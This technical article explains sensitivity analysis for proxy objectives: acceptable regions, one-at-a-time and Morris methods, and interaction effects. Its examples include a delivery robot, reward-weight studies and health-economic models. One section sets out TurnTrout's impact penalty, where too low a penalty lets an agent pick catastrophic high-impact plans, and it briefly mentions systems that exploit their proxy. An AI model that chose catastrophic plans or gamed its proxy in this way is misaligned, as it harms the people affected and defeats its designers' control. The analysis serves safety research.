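# Mapping where a proxy objective stays acceptable: sensitivity analysis of its parameters

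## Background: a proxy, its parameters and the acceptable region

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how the outputs of a system depend on its inputs. It has roots in the statistical design of experiments of the early twentieth century and began to take shape as a field in the 1970s and 1980s, as computers for mathematical modelling spread. Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues sketch this history in *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis*. The method can be applied to systems that optimise a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what their designers want. The designers seldom know the right values for the proxy's parameters (weights, penalties, limits), but they can use sensitivity analysis to find the range of values over which the resulting behaviour is still good enough.

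The true objective is what the designers want, and it is usually impossible to measure in full. The system instead optimises a measurable stand-in, called the proxy objective, or proxy for short. The policy is the rule by which the system chooses its actions. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth notes that we care about education but measure test scores, and care about health but count steps. He also describes a university department that wants good research and counts publications. The policy here is whatever rule the researchers follow in deciding what to write and when to submit it. At first, the drive for more papers produces more good research. But because time is short, a department that looks only at the count ends up submitting many variations of the same paper.

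Neth distinguishes several ways a proxy can miss its target. It may leave out features that matter, as a publication count leaves out originality. It may track something that merely correlates with the goal. Or it may contain the right features but combine them wrongly. For example, people may settle for x + y when the true value is αx + βy and nobody knows α and β. Sensitivity analysis of the parameters bears most directly on this last fault. It cannot add a missing feature such as originality, but it can show that no parameter values give acceptable results, in which case the problem lies in the proxy's form.

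### Four kinds of parameter

Suppose the department turns its count into a points scheme and pays a bonus on the total. A book earns three points and an article one, and these values are weights inside the proxy. At most four articles a year earn points, which is a limit in the specification. How long journals take to referee a paper and how many papers they reject are conditions of the environment, which the department doesn't control and which may change after the scheme starts. Optimisation strength is how hard the system searches for a high proxy score. People will search harder for easy points if the bonus is worth half a salary than if it is worth a dinner. For a machine, optimisation strength may be the length of training or the number of candidates it compares before picking one.

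Razavi and colleagues define inputs broadly to include model parameters, boundary conditions, assumptions and constraints. Weights, limits and environmental conditions fit this definition easily. Optimisation strength is a less usual input, because many of the models in that literature simulate a physical process, such as the flow of water, and have nothing to optimise. It should be included for proxies because it can rise without anyone changing the scheme, and a stronger search can make a previously acceptable setting fail.

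A parameter setting is one choice of values for all the parameters under study, and the nominal setting is the one the analysis starts from. The four-article cap is part of what the researchers optimise against, so an analyst may vary it like any other parameter. The standard the department later uses to judge its research is separate and must stay fixed while the parameters vary.

### The acceptable region

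That standard is the acceptability criterion: a list of limits that the outcome must meet. Write θ for a parameter setting and π_θ for the policy in use at that setting. Let g₁, …, gₘ be measures of the outcome and c₁, …, cₘ the limits on them. The acceptable region is then

A = { θ : gᵢ(π_θ, θ) ≤ cᵢ for every i from 1 to m }.

An "at least" requirement fits the same form with its sign reversed. When outcomes vary between runs, a measure can be the breach rate (the probability that a run crosses a stated limit) or the tail loss (the average loss over the worst few per cent of runs). A feasibility map is an estimate of A that marks settings as acceptable, unacceptable or undecided.

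A setting must meet every limit to lie in the acceptable region. One that meets four limits by a wide margin but misses the fifth is outside it, however good its average result. The region may also be empty.

For some models, one can write down the acceptable region exactly. Chan and Maaz (2024) do this in *Exact sensitivity analysis of Markov reward processes via algebraic geometry* for a kind of model that health economists use to decide whether a treatment is worth its cost. In these models, a patient moves at random between states of health, and each state earns a reward per period. The acceptable region is the set of parameter values for which the expected total reward reaches a threshold T.

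A two-state version is small enough to do by hand. A patient who is well earns r per period and stays well with probability p; otherwise the patient dies and earns nothing more. With a discount factor λ, the expected total is r / (1 − λp), and so the threshold condition becomes

r ≥ T(1 − λp).

With λ = 0.9 and T = 5, the acceptable region is everything on or above the line r = 5 − 4.5p. If the patient stays well with probability 0.9, a reward of 0.95 per period is enough; at probability 0.5, the reward must be at least 2.75. In larger models the boundary is curved, but it still separates acceptable parameter values from unacceptable ones. Chan and Maaz show that such conditions reduce to polynomial inequalities. They divide the parameter space into cells within which each polynomial keeps the same sign, so the points in a cell are either all acceptable or all unacceptable.

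The best and worst cases alone are not enough to identify which patients clear the threshold. In the small model with r fixed at 2, the total reward rises from about 3.6 to about 10.5 as p goes from 0.5 to 0.9. The threshold of 5 lies between these extremes, so some patients clear it and others don't. The inequality shows that patients clear it when p is at least two thirds.

### Measuring the limits by something other than the proxy

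The definition leaves the choice of the measures gᵢ open. The proxy score is a bad choice, though it is the easiest because it is already available. The system was optimized to raise that score, so a high value shows that the search went well and very little else. The score's units also change with the parameters. If the department doubles all its points, every total doubles even though nobody has written more.

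A proxy sometimes matches the true objective exactly. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of proving a precisely stated theorem, where a sound proof checker decides success. Most tasks have no such checker. The paper's main example is a self-driving car. The true objective is to drive safely and comfortably, which nobody knows how to write as a formula, so a natural proxy is to imitate human drivers. The car then learns some undesirable habits, such as rolling slowly through stop signs. A subtler problem is that ordinary driving dominates the average loss, so rare hazards barely affect it. On a wide road, for example, a human may drift a little to either side, and a model can lower its imitation loss by predicting this harmless drift more exactly.

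Suppose one situation in 10,000 is a hazard, and model A does better than model B by 0.001 in each routine situation but worse by 1.0 in each hazard. Averaged over all situations, A gains about 0.001 from the routine ones and loses 0.0001 from the hazards. A is therefore the better driver by the proxy, even though it is the one that crashes.

They propose replacing the single proxy with a collection of requirements, each with a loss function, a distribution of situations on which to measure it, and a threshold of acceptable loss. One requirement might measure imitation on ordinary roads. Another might measure the probability of collision on a distribution made up mostly of hazards, so that hazards no longer carry little weight because they are rare. The aim is to minimise the probability that the loss on a requirement drawn from the collection exceeds its threshold. Once the car meets the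 imitation threshold, it gets no further credit for imitating better, so better imitation cannot make up for a failure on hazards.

This is close to the acceptable region defined above, which has a short list of requirements and demands that all of them be met. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua instead sample requirements from a large population and tolerate violations of a small share of that population. This looser standard lets them calculate how much testing is enough. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and developers draw 60 requirements at random and test the model on 35 fresh examples for each. A model that violates more than a tenth of all requirements by more than 0.1 then has at most a 5% chance of passing all 60 tests. (The figures come from putting these tolerances into Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's formula.) The guarantee covers a model fixed before the test. Developers who use the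 results to alter the model or choose between models need fresh tests, or an analysis that accounts for this.

This captures the true objective only as far as the collection represents it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that many near-duplicates can leave important parts of the task unspecified, and that an AI system that writes the requirements may share blind spots with the system under test. Neth makes the more general point that even a set of proxies can miss what matters if nobody can measure it. The measures gᵢ are therefore stand-ins too. They are useful because the system is not optimising them, and they lose much of their value as evidence once someone adds them to the proxy.

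### A fixed policy or a policy optimised again

In the definition, θ appears twice, once through the policy and once directly. People often run together two questions that this notation separates.

One question is whether a fixed policy stays acceptable as conditions change. The policy is π₀, which the system found at the nominal setting, and it is acceptable at θ if gᵢ(π₀, θ) ≤ cᵢ for every i. This question matters for a system already in use whose developers have stopped training it. The other question is whether the system stays acceptable if it optimises again at each setting. The policy is then π_θ, the one that scores best on the proxy at θ, and it can differ between settings. This question matters for designers who are still choosing the weights and for owners of systems that retrain themselves from time to time.

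The acceptable region can differ depending on whether the policy is held fixed or optimised again when a parameter changes, and neither region need contain the other. For example, a car that learned to drive on dry roads will keep its dry-road speeds in the rain if its policy is fixed, and it will skid. If it optimises again in the wet with a proxy that penalises skidding, it will slow down and drive acceptably. The result reverses if the road stays dry and the weight on skidding is cut to a tenth. The car with the fixed policy drives as before, because the weight affects its driving only through optimisation, while the car that optimises again speeds up, perhaps past the limit. A feasibility map is therefore hard to use unless it is labelled with whether the policy was fixed or optimised again.

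The weights inside the proxy therefore matter only through their effect on the policy. For example, *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (2020) studies rules for moving patients into intensive care early, each with its own transfer threshold. In one analysis, someone had to choose a reward value, and raising it from 240 to 260 (about 8%) changed the best rule from rule 8 to rule 4. Where the best threshold stayed the same, changes in the reward values did not affect the hospital's worst-case performance.

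The health-economic model of Chan and Maaz falls on the fixed-policy side because a Markov reward process contains no decisions. The treatment is fixed, and only the disease and the costs vary. Other work turns the fixed-policy question into a design method. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers, among other cases, a designer who knows only that the rewards lie in some set and wants one policy to serve for all of them. In one of the paper's examples, the best such policy randomises with probability one half, a hedge that would be unnecessary if the system could look up the true reward and optimise again.

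The fixed-policy question also takes much less compute to answer. It needs one round of optimisation and then an evaluation at each setting, whereas the re-optimised question needs a round of optimisation at every setting, and for a large machine-learning system each round may be a training run. A frozen policy that passes at one setting of the proxy's weights will pass at all of them, so a fixed-policy map of those weights can be falsely reassuring if it is reported as an answer to the re-optimised question. The difference in compute makes that substitution tempting.

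### Mapping, ranking and staying optimal

Many sensitivity-analysis methods serve purposes other than drawing a region. Qian and Mahdi (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences*, name three aims. Ranking orders the inputs by their effect on the output. Screening finds the inputs that hardly matter, so that the analyst can fix them. Mapping finds which input values produce a particular result, such as a stable model. They write that most techniques can rank or screen but not map, and none of the fourteen methods in their summary has mapping as its stated aim. Razavi and colleagues similarly complain that the field as a whole is defined more by method than by purpose, so people often take their purpose from what their method does.

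A toy model of Qian and Mahdi's shows the gap:

Y = X₁² + X₂X₃ + X₄.

They set every input to 0.1 and raise each by 10% in turn. The output rises by 8.33% for X₄, 1.75% for X₁, and 0.83% for each of X₂ and X₃, so X₄ ranks first. This ranking does not determine which combinations of inputs are acceptable. Suppose we add a limit that is not in their paper, Y ≤ 0.5, and keep X₂ and X₃ at 0.1. The limit then becomes X₁² + X₄ ≤ 0.49, and X₁ = 0.6 with X₄ = 0.2 fails it because the left side is 0.56. The ranking also holds only near the starting point. A small step in X₁ changes the output by about 2X₁ times the step, while a small step in X₄ changes it by exactly the step, so X₁ has the larger effect per unit once it is above 0.5.

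Ranking parameters by their influence is still useful. Someone who has twenty parameters and can do only two hundred runs should use a ranking to choose the few worth mapping. But knowing that the wear penalty matters most isn't enough to determine whether a wear penalty of 0.8 is acceptable.

The acceptable region can differ from the region in which one policy remains optimal, though the two are easy to confuse. Threshold analysis in health economics typically looks for the point where the optimal policy changes. For example, *Cost-effectiveness of the anti-fibrotics for the treatment of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, a study of drugs for a disease that scars the lungs, varied each parameter while holding the others constant, to find where the cost-effective strategy would change if society pays up to $100,000 per unit of benefit. The new strategy may be just as acceptable as the old one,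 and the old one may have become unacceptable well before that point.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard model of sequential decisions whose outcomes are partly random. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) describes how, for any policy in an MDP, a set of linear inequalities defines the reward functions under which that policy is optimal. These reward functions form a convex region with flat sides. The regions tile the space of possible reward functions, with one region for each policy that is optimal under some reward function. Crossing from one region to the next changes which policy is optimal.

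The acceptable region is simplest when only the weights vary, the system optimises exactly, and the measures of acceptability do not involve the weights. Every setting inside a tile then produces the same policy and the same outcome, so either the whole tile is acceptable or none of it is. The acceptable region is a union of tiles (ignoring ties on shared edges), and its boundary follows some of the tile edges but usually not all of them. An analyst who stops at the first edge, where the nominal policy ceases to be optimal, may therefore leave out many acceptable settings. When conditions of the environment also vary, the outcome can change within a tile, and the boundary of the acceptable region may pass through the inside of a tile.

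### The running example: a delivery robot

Take a robot that carries parcels along the corridors of a building. Its designers want prompt deliveries and no harm to anyone on the way, which is the true objective. They have no formula for harm. They do know that the robot's parts wear faster at speed, and they use wear as a stand-in for risk. The robot chooses a speed v to maximise the proxy

a·v − ½·b·v²,

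where a is the weight on deliveries and b the weight on wear. The first term grows in step with speed and the second with its square, so for positive a and b the score rises, reaches a peak and falls. The slope, a − b·v, is zero at the peak, which gives the chosen speed:

v* = a / b.

The nominal setting is a = b = 1, and the nominal speed is therefore 1, in whatever unit suits the building. The outcome is acceptable if

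0.5 ≤ v* ≤ 1.5.

At speeds below 0.5 the robot delivers too little to be useful, and at speeds above 1.5 it is not safe. Both limits apply to speed, which anyone can check with a stopwatch without knowing a or b. Speed is not the same as safety, but it is at least not the quantity that the robot maximises.

The parameters under study are the two weights, a and b. The specification has no speed cap, the floor stays as it is, and the robot finds the peak of its score exactly. The robot re-optimises its speed each time the weights change. If its speed were fixed at 1, it would pass for any a and b. Speed 1 is optimal only when a equals b. With a = 1.1 and b = 1, the robot moves at 1.1, which is a different policy but still acceptable. With a = 2 and b = 1, it moves at 2, well over the safe limit, and its proxy score is 2, four times the nominal score of 0.5.

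## Changing one parameter at a time

The simplest way to look for the acceptable region, called one-at-a-time analysis, is to start at the nominal setting, change one parameter while holding the others fixed, and note where the outcome stops being acceptable. This gives an acceptable interval for each parameter, which is a slice through the region along that parameter's axis.

### The procedure

The analyst first checks that the nominal setting is acceptable. For the delivery robot, a = b = 1 gives a speed of 1, which is between the limits of 0.5 and 1.5.

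Each parameter then needs a range that covers every value someone might plausibly choose or end up with, and that preferably extends past the point of failure on both sides. If every value in the range passes, the analyst knows only that the acceptable interval is at least that wide.

The step size determines how precisely we can locate the ends of the acceptable interval. Suppose we try the delivery weight a in steps of 0.25, from 0.25 to 2. The robot passes at every value tried from 0.5 to 1.5 and fails at 0.25 and 1.75, so we know each end to within one step. With the same step size for the wear weight b, the robot passes from 0.75 to 2 and fails at 0.5 and 2.25. We can narrow the gap between 0.5 and 0.75 by trying midpoints, each of which halves the gap. A b of 0.625 gives a speed of 1.6, which is too fast, and 0.6875 gives about 1.45, which is fine. Trying midpoints works only if the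 outcome crosses the limit once inside the gap, and it won't reveal failing values between two passing ones elsewhere in the range.

The robot always finds the exact peak of its score, so one run per parameter value is enough. A system that learns can give different results at the same value, because the same policy meets different situations in different episodes and the same training procedure produces different policies from different random starts. Running more episodes averages out the differences between situations, but measuring the effect of the random start requires repeating the training.

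For the robot, we can solve for the ends of each acceptable interval without a search. With b = 1, the speed equals a, so the interval for a runs from 0.5 to 1.5. With a = 1, the speed is 1/b, so the interval for b runs from 2/3 to 2. The delivery weight can therefore be off by 50% in either direction, while the wear weight can double but can fall by only a third. Each interval holds only while the other weight stays at 1.

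Analysts often draw such results as a tornado diagram. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, explain that the analyst tries two values of each parameter and draws a bar showing how far the output moves. The longest bar goes on top, so the stack narrows downwards like a funnel. If we cut and raise each of the robot's weights by half, the speed ranges from 0.67 to 2 for b and from 0.5 to 1.5 for a, so the bar for b goes on top. It helps to draw the acceptability limits as vertical lines across the bars. The bar for b then extends past the line at 1.5, while the bar for a just touches both lines.

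The diagram does not show the value of b at which the robot became too fast. With only two values per parameter, it also cannot show whether the response is curved, as Kozlova and Yeomans point out. A spider diagram plots the output against the percentage change in each parameter, at several values, so readers can see roughly where each curve crosses a limit. But every parameter has to change by the same percentages, which is awkward if the designers know one number to within 5% and another only to within a factor of ten.

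### An exact case: the impact penalty

An impact penalty is a charge against an agent's score for how much its plan disturbs the world. If the charge is too high, the agent does nothing, and if it is too low, the agent may do something catastrophic. TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, works out what happens in between. (TurnTrout is the pen name of Alex Turner, an AI researcher.)

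The agent has a finite list of plans. Each plan has a utility u, which is its score on the task, and an impact I. The agent picks the plan that maximises

u − I/R.

R is the only parameter. A small R makes impact expensive, and a very large R makes the agent ignore it. Now take two plans, A and B, where B has more utility and more impact. The agent prefers B when

u_B − I_B/R > u_A − I_A/R.

Collecting the utilities on one side and the impacts on the other, and then multiplying by R, gives

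R > (I_B − I_A) / (u_B − u_A).

So the agent switches from A to B when R equals the difference in impact divided by the difference in utility.

TurnTrout illustrates this with a choice of odd jobs. Mowing a lawn pays 20 dollars and takes an hour, while a newspaper route pays 45 dollars and takes four hours. Dollars are the utility and hours the impact, so 1/R is the value of an hour in dollars. Mowing beats staying at home once R exceeds 1/20, and the newspapers beat mowing once R exceeds

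(4 − 1) / (45 − 20) = 3/25.

At that point an hour is worth 8.33 dollars, and either job leaves a net gain of 11.67 dollars. The R values split into three intervals: no work up to 0.05, the lawn from 0.05 to 0.12, and the newspapers above 0.12. A third job, tending a garden for an hour for 15 dollars, is never chosen because mowing pays more for the same time.

The switch depends on the extra three hours the newspaper route takes compared with the lawn. Those hours bring in only 25 dollars, or 8.33 an hour, so the lawn is the better choice for anyone who values an hour at more than that. The route's overall rate of 11.25 dollars an hour gives the wrong switching point. Someone who values an hour at 10 dollars gains 5 dollars from the newspapers but 10 from the lawn.

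TurnTrout proves that each plan is best on at most one interval of R. Each plan's score is a straight line when plotted against 1/R, and a straight line can be the highest of several on only one stretch. These intervals are a one-dimensional version of the tiles described earlier. As R grows, each switch to a new best plan brings more utility and more impact. A criterion that sets a minimum utility and a maximum impact is therefore met on one unbroken interval of R, or on none at all. If the worker has to earn at least 15 dollars and be home within three hours, the acceptable interval is the lawn plan's, from 0.05 to 0.12.

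Nobody can list all the plans open to a capable agent, so TurnTrout looks for bounds on where the switches can fall. Suppose a reasonable plan becomes best by R₁ at the latest, and no catastrophic plan can be best before R₂. The line of R values is α-buffered if

R₂ ≥ (1 + α)R₁.

With α = 1, for example, R can double after the agent has become useful before any catastrophe is possible.

Proving a buffer takes four numbers. Scale utility so that it lies between 0 and 1, and let u_low and u_high be the utilities of the worst and best reasonable plans. Let I_ok be the most impact a reasonable plan can have and I_cat the least impact a catastrophe can have. (Reasonable plans that another plan beats outright don't count, since the agent never picks them.) The best reasonable plan beats every plan with utility below u_low once R exceeds

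R₁ = I_ok / (u_high − u_low),

because the difference in impact is at most I_ok and the difference in utility is at least u_high − u_low. A catastrophe has utility of at most 1 and impact of at least I_cat, so it cannot beat a reasonable plan until R exceeds

R₂ = (I_cat − I_ok) / (1 − u_low).

If every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the reasonable plans have utilities from 0.4 to 0.7, then setting I_ok to 1 gives R₁ = 1/0.3, or about 3.3, and R₂ = 9/0.6 = 15. R₂/R₁ is 4.5, so α is 3.5. (TurnTrout's post gives 4.5 for α, but by its own definition that number is 1 + α.) If the reasonable plans' utilities range only from 0.5 to 0.7, R₁ rises to 5, R₂ rises to 18, and α falls to 2.6.

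The proof depends heavily on the tenfold gap in impact. That gap exists only if the impact measure assigns every catastrophe a far higher impact than any useful work, which is the hard part of designing such a measure. TurnTrout concedes that the reasoning about this will remain informal. The proof also assumes that the agent finds the exact best plan. Because the buffer is a ratio, it does not make any particular starting value of R safe. If one unit of impact is a large amount, R = 1 may already exceed R₂. TurnTrout suggests starting at the impact of making one paperclip and raising R by that amount each time.

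The result also depends on the ceiling on utility. Donald Hobson, commenting on the post, imagined a plan with an impact of 10⁵⁰ and a utility of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which the agent would choose at almost any R. He preferred a hard limit, under which the agent takes the best plan with impact no greater than R. In the example above, any limit from 1 to just under 10 allows all the reasonable plans and excludes every catastrophe, however high its utility. This raises the guaranteed ratio from 4.5 to 10. TurnTrout replied that utility is assumed to lie between 0 and 1, which rules out Hobson's plan, and that there are theoretical reasons to avoid hard limits.

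### Reward weights in practice

Designers of learned systems usually have no formula for the outcome, so they must train and test the system at each parameter value. In *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*, Lee and Kong (2025) did this for a simulated car that skids on a slippery road. A sideways kick to the rear wheels starts the skid, and up to two obstacles stand 30 to 70 metres ahead. The car succeeds if it regains its grip without spinning, leaving the road or hitting anything.

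The car's reward has three weighted terms: distance from obstacles (weight 0.8), progress along the road (0.2), and an auxiliary term for smooth, stable driving close to the original path (0.2). At the end, the car also receives a fixed bonus of 50 points if it succeeded or a fixed penalty of 50 points if it failed. Including success in the proxy is not ideal, but the definition of success stays the same when the three weights change.

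At the nominal weights, the car succeeded in 81.8% of 500 test episodes. Lee and Kong judge that in 87 of the 91 failures the obstacles left no way through, so the success rate was already close to the best attainable. They then raised and lowered each weight by 50%, one at a time, and tested each trained policy over 100 episodes.

| Weight changed | Success when cut by half | Success when raised by half |
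|---|---|---|
| Distance from obstacles | 78% | 65% |
| Progress | 59% | 73% |
| Auxiliary | 38% | 66% |

All six changes lowered the success rate. In a tornado diagram, both halves of every bar would fall on the same side of the nominal result, so a bar drawn only between the two outer values would leave that result out. Halving the weight of the auxiliary term lowered the success rate most, even though that term had only a sixth of the total weight. Lee and Kong conclude that the nominal weights strike the best balance. Their results support this against the six alternatives they tried, but a better setting could exist between the tested values or where more than one weight changes at once.

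To turn the table into intervals, we need a limit. Suppose that 70% success is acceptable (this figure is not Lee and Kong's). Two of the six settings have measured success rates that meet this limit. But with 100 episodes, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus eight to ten percentage points. Only the settings at 59% and 38% are clearly below the limit, and none is clearly above it, although the one at 78% very nearly is. The other four could be on either side of it. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 800 episodes per setting. Lee and Kong also don't report repeating the training for each setting, so part of any difference between settings may come from the random start of training.

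In the same paper, Lee and Kong tested a fixed policy by changing the car's mass, its resistance to turning and the road's friction by 20%, one at a time, without retraining. Most changes made little difference, but with 20% less friction, the success rate fell to 37%. They explain that the tyres could not produce enough sideways force to recover, even at full counter-steer. Retraining might not help much there.

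Other tasks are much less sensitive to parameter changes. In *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) trained 517 policies, most of them for a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. In one task, the arm had four seconds to press the button whose colour matched a display. The reward included a bonus for pressing the right button, a penalty for distance from it and, in some versions, a penalty for effort.

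Without the effort penalty, every bonus weight that Selder and colleagues tried from 0.5 to 100, a 200-fold range, gave 100% success. At 0.25 and below, the arm typically approached the buttons but failed to press them. The largest weights slowed training, which took 12 million steps at a weight of 8 and 24 million at 100. Changing the distance weight between 0.1 and 10 hardly mattered, also without the effort penalty. Raising the effort weight was riskier. Depending on how they measured effort, values of 2 or more tended to lower success, and above 10 the arm could not do the task under three of the four effort models.

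An interval found on one task may not carry over to another. When the arm instead had to keep its finger inside a moving target, a bonus weight of 8 made it less accurate, while weights from 0.125 to 1 worked well. Selder and colleagues suspect this is because the arm collects the bonus at every time step in this task but only once per trial in the other.

The width of the acceptable interval also depends on the measure used. At low distance weights without an effort penalty, some arms tapped the button with the back of the hand and needed several attempts. These arms still count as successful if the criterion is the share of buttons pressed. Someone who wants to simulate how people move would probably reject them, which would narrow the acceptable interval for the distance weight.

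Selder and colleagues first trained each version of the button task from seven random starts, found little variation in most cases, and cut the number to three or one for some versions. This seems sensible when the number of training runs is limited, although they made the cuts particularly for versions that performed badly. For a map, extra runs are most useful near the boundary, where a single unlucky start can change whether a version is judged acceptable.

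### Why the method is popular

One-at-a-time analysis takes relatively little computation. With k parameters, each tried at its nominal value and two others, it needs 2k + 1 settings, whereas trying every combination needs 3ᵏ. For ten parameters, that is 21 settings against 59,049. Selder and colleagues report that one training run takes 12 to 72 hours on a modern workstation. Even at 12 hours per run, a single workstation would need ten and a half days for the 21 settings and about eighty years for the 59,049.

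Changing one parameter at a time also shows which parameter caused a change in the results. Lee and Kong halved only the auxiliary weight, and success fell to 38%, so they could attribute the drop to that weight. If they had changed all three weights at once, they could not have told from that one result which weight caused the drop.

Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, suggest further reasons why modellers change one parameter at a time. Modellers tend to trust their nominal setting and are reluctant to move far from it. Models also crash more often when several inputs change at once, though Saltelli and colleagues see this as an advantage because it exposes errors in the code. They also cite the economist Edward Leamer, who thought that people might avoid fuller methods because the results reveal too much. A client who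 hopes a project will make money may not welcome a distribution that runs from large losses to large gains.

The method also fully answers some questions. If the designers of an impact-limited agent can still change only R, the interval for R is the whole acceptable region. A failure also rules out the setting where it occurs, regardless of the results at other settings. For example, the robot goes too fast at a = 1 and b = 0.5, so that setting is outside the acceptable region.

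Many fields rely on the method well beyond such cases. Kozlova and Yeomans reviewed 131 papers on real options, a way of valuing the freedom to delay, expand or abandon an investment, and found that the papers relied heavily on one-at-a-time analysis and seldom used anything broader. In health economics, Chan and Maaz cite a finding that 86% of cost-effectiveness studies vary one parameter at a time and 45% vary several. Saltelli and colleagues examined highly cited papers from a range of disciplines and concluded that many fail to explore the input space properly.

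### Runs that stay near the axes

Critics mainly object that changing one parameter at a time leaves many combinations untested. If three parameters are each scaled to a range of length 1, the possible settings fill a cube with the nominal setting at its centre. Moving one parameter to its limit reaches the middle of a face, so no run comes near a corner, where all three parameters are at an extreme.

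Saltelli and colleagues picture a ball that just fits inside the cube. Every one-at-a-time run lies inside the ball or on its surface. The ball has a radius of 1/2, so its volume is

(4/3)·π·(1/2)³ = π/6,

or about 52% of the cube. In ten dimensions, the same calculation gives

π⁵ / (5! · 2¹⁰),

which is about 0.0025. The ball now fills only 0.25% of the cube, and the other 99.75% contains no runs at all. Zonta, Jovanovic Buha and colleagues (2025), in *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model*, a study of lithium-ion batteries, add that even 0.25% is a very generous upper bound. The runs lie on ten lines through the centre of the ball, and they leave the rest of the ball empty too.

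These percentages don't measure how wrong an analysis is, because any finite set of runs has zero volume, even if the runs are spread evenly through the cube. The error depends on whether the untried settings behave as expected from the runs on the axes. If the effects of the parameters add up, runs along the axes are enough to work out the outcome everywhere, including at the corners. Otherwise, the outcomes at the corners may differ from those obtained by adding the effects, and in ten dimensions a corner is about 3.2 times as far from the centre as the middle of a face.

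In the simulated arm, Selder and colleagues could vary the distance weight a hundredfold with little effect when there was no effort penalty, but small distance weights led to failure with two of their effort models. A designer who had mapped the distance weight first and added the effort penalty afterwards would have relied on a range that was no longer acceptable.

### Many starting points: the Morris method

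The Morris method, or elementary effects test, also changes one parameter at a time, but does so from many starting points. The analyst picks a starting point at random and changes one parameter by a fixed step, then changes another from the new setting, and so on until each of the k parameters has moved once. This takes k + 1 runs and gives each parameter one elementary effect, the change in the outcome divided by the step. With r starting points, the procedure takes r(k + 1) runs.

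The analyst then computes the mean and standard deviation of each parameter's elementary effects. The mean measures how much the parameter matters overall. Analysts often average the absolute values of the effects so that increases and decreases don't cancel. The standard deviation measures how much the effect depends on where the change starts. Because the method captures this dependence, Saltelli and colleagues class it as global, even though only one parameter changes at each step.

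In this example, the robot uses a step of 0.5 and three starting points, chosen by hand to keep the numbers simple. It changes a first and then b.

| Starting point | Speeds along the way | Effect of a | Effect of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | 1, 2, 1 | 2 | −2 |
| a = 1.5, b = 1 | 1.5, 2, 1.33 | 1 | −1.33 |
| a = 1, b = 2 | 0.5, 0.75, 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

The average size of the effect is about 1.2 for both weights, so neither matters much more than the other. The standard deviations are large by comparison, at about 0.8 and 0.9. A one-at-a-time analysis of a from the nominal setting would have missed this variation, because it would have found an effect of exactly 1 at every step. The effect of a varies here only because b does. The effect of b varies partly because a does and partly because a/b is curved in b, and the standard deviation alone does not show how much each contributes.

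The method takes a moderate number of runs, such as 189 for nine starting points and twenty parameters. For Lee and Kong's three reward weights, four starting points would take 16 trainings, compared with the six they needed beyond the nominal one. But the method compares outcomes in pairs, and with 100 episodes each, the difference between two success rates has a standard error of about six percentage points. Some of the spread in the effects would then be noise, so the analyst would need more episodes and repeated trainings before attributing the spread to the other weights.

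The Morris method is designed for ranking and screening, but its runs also help with mapping, because the analyst can check each one against the acceptability limits. In the robot's nine runs, two settings fail, both at a speed of 2. The setting a = 2, b = 1.5 passes with a speed of 1.33, even though a = 2 is well outside the acceptable interval for a.

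## Changing parameters together

The delivery robot's speed can be unacceptable even when each weight is within its own acceptable interval. This is more dangerous than missing an acceptable setting outside the intervals, because someone who has found an interval for each parameter may assume that any combination within them is safe.

### The wedge and the box

The robot's intervals are 0.5 to 1.5 for a (with b at 1) and 2/3 to 2 for b (with a at 1). If we plot a against b, the two intervals form a box. At one corner, where a = 1.5 and b = 2/3, the robot moves at 2.25, which is 50% above the safe limit. At the opposite corner, where a = 0.5 and b = 2, it moves at 0.25, which is half the minimum.

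The true acceptable region follows from the limits on speed. Multiplying 0.5 ≤ a/b ≤ 1.5 by b gives

0.5b ≤ a ≤ 1.5b.

This is a wedge with its point at the origin, and its edges cut two triangles off the box. The triangle where the robot is too fast has legs of 1/2 and 1/3, so its area is 1/12. The one where it is too slow has legs of 1/2 and 1, so its area is 1/4. The box has an area of 4/3, so the robot is too fast in 6.25% of it, too slow in 18.75%, and acceptable in the remaining 75%.

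The wedge also extends indefinitely beyond the box. With a = b = 10, the robot moves at exactly the nominal speed, because multiplying both weights by ten multiplies every score by ten and doesn't move the peak. In any proxy that is a weighted sum, only the ratios of the weights affect which policy is best. A designer can therefore replace the robot's two intervals with a single one, 0.5 to 1.5 for a/b.

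Designers often know only that each number might be off by some percentage, in either direction. They then need the simultaneous tolerance, the largest percentage by which all the parameters may be off at once. If both weights may be off by a fraction t, the robot is fastest when a is too high and b too low, so we need

(1 + t) / (1 − t) ≤ 1.5,

which gives t ≤ 0.2. The robot is slowest when the errors go the other way, and the lower speed limit then allows t up to 1/3. The simultaneous tolerance is therefore 20%, although a alone could move by 50% and b alone by at least a third.

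The tolerance depends on the nominal speed. A nominal speed of 1 is halfway between the limits of 0.5 and 1.5. Errors in the weights multiply the speed, so a nominal speed at the geometric mean of the limits, about 0.87, would raise the tolerance to almost 27%.

### Interaction and accumulation

There are two reasons why separately acceptable changes can fail together. One is interaction, the part of an effect that appears only when parameters change together. For two parameters that move from a₀ to a₁ and from b₀ to b₁, the interaction is

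f(a₁, b₁) − f(a₁, b₀) − f(a₀, b₁) + f(a₀, b₀),

where f is the outcome. This is zero whenever the joint effect equals the sum of the separate ones.

The product x₁x₂ is an extreme case. Let both inputs range from −1 to 1, and start with both at zero. Changing either input alone leaves the product at zero, so a one-at-a-time analysis finds no effect. If the limit is x₁x₂ ≤ 0.5, each input passes over its entire range when varied alone, but the product reaches 1 when both are 1 or both are −1, and about 8% of the input square exceeds the limit.

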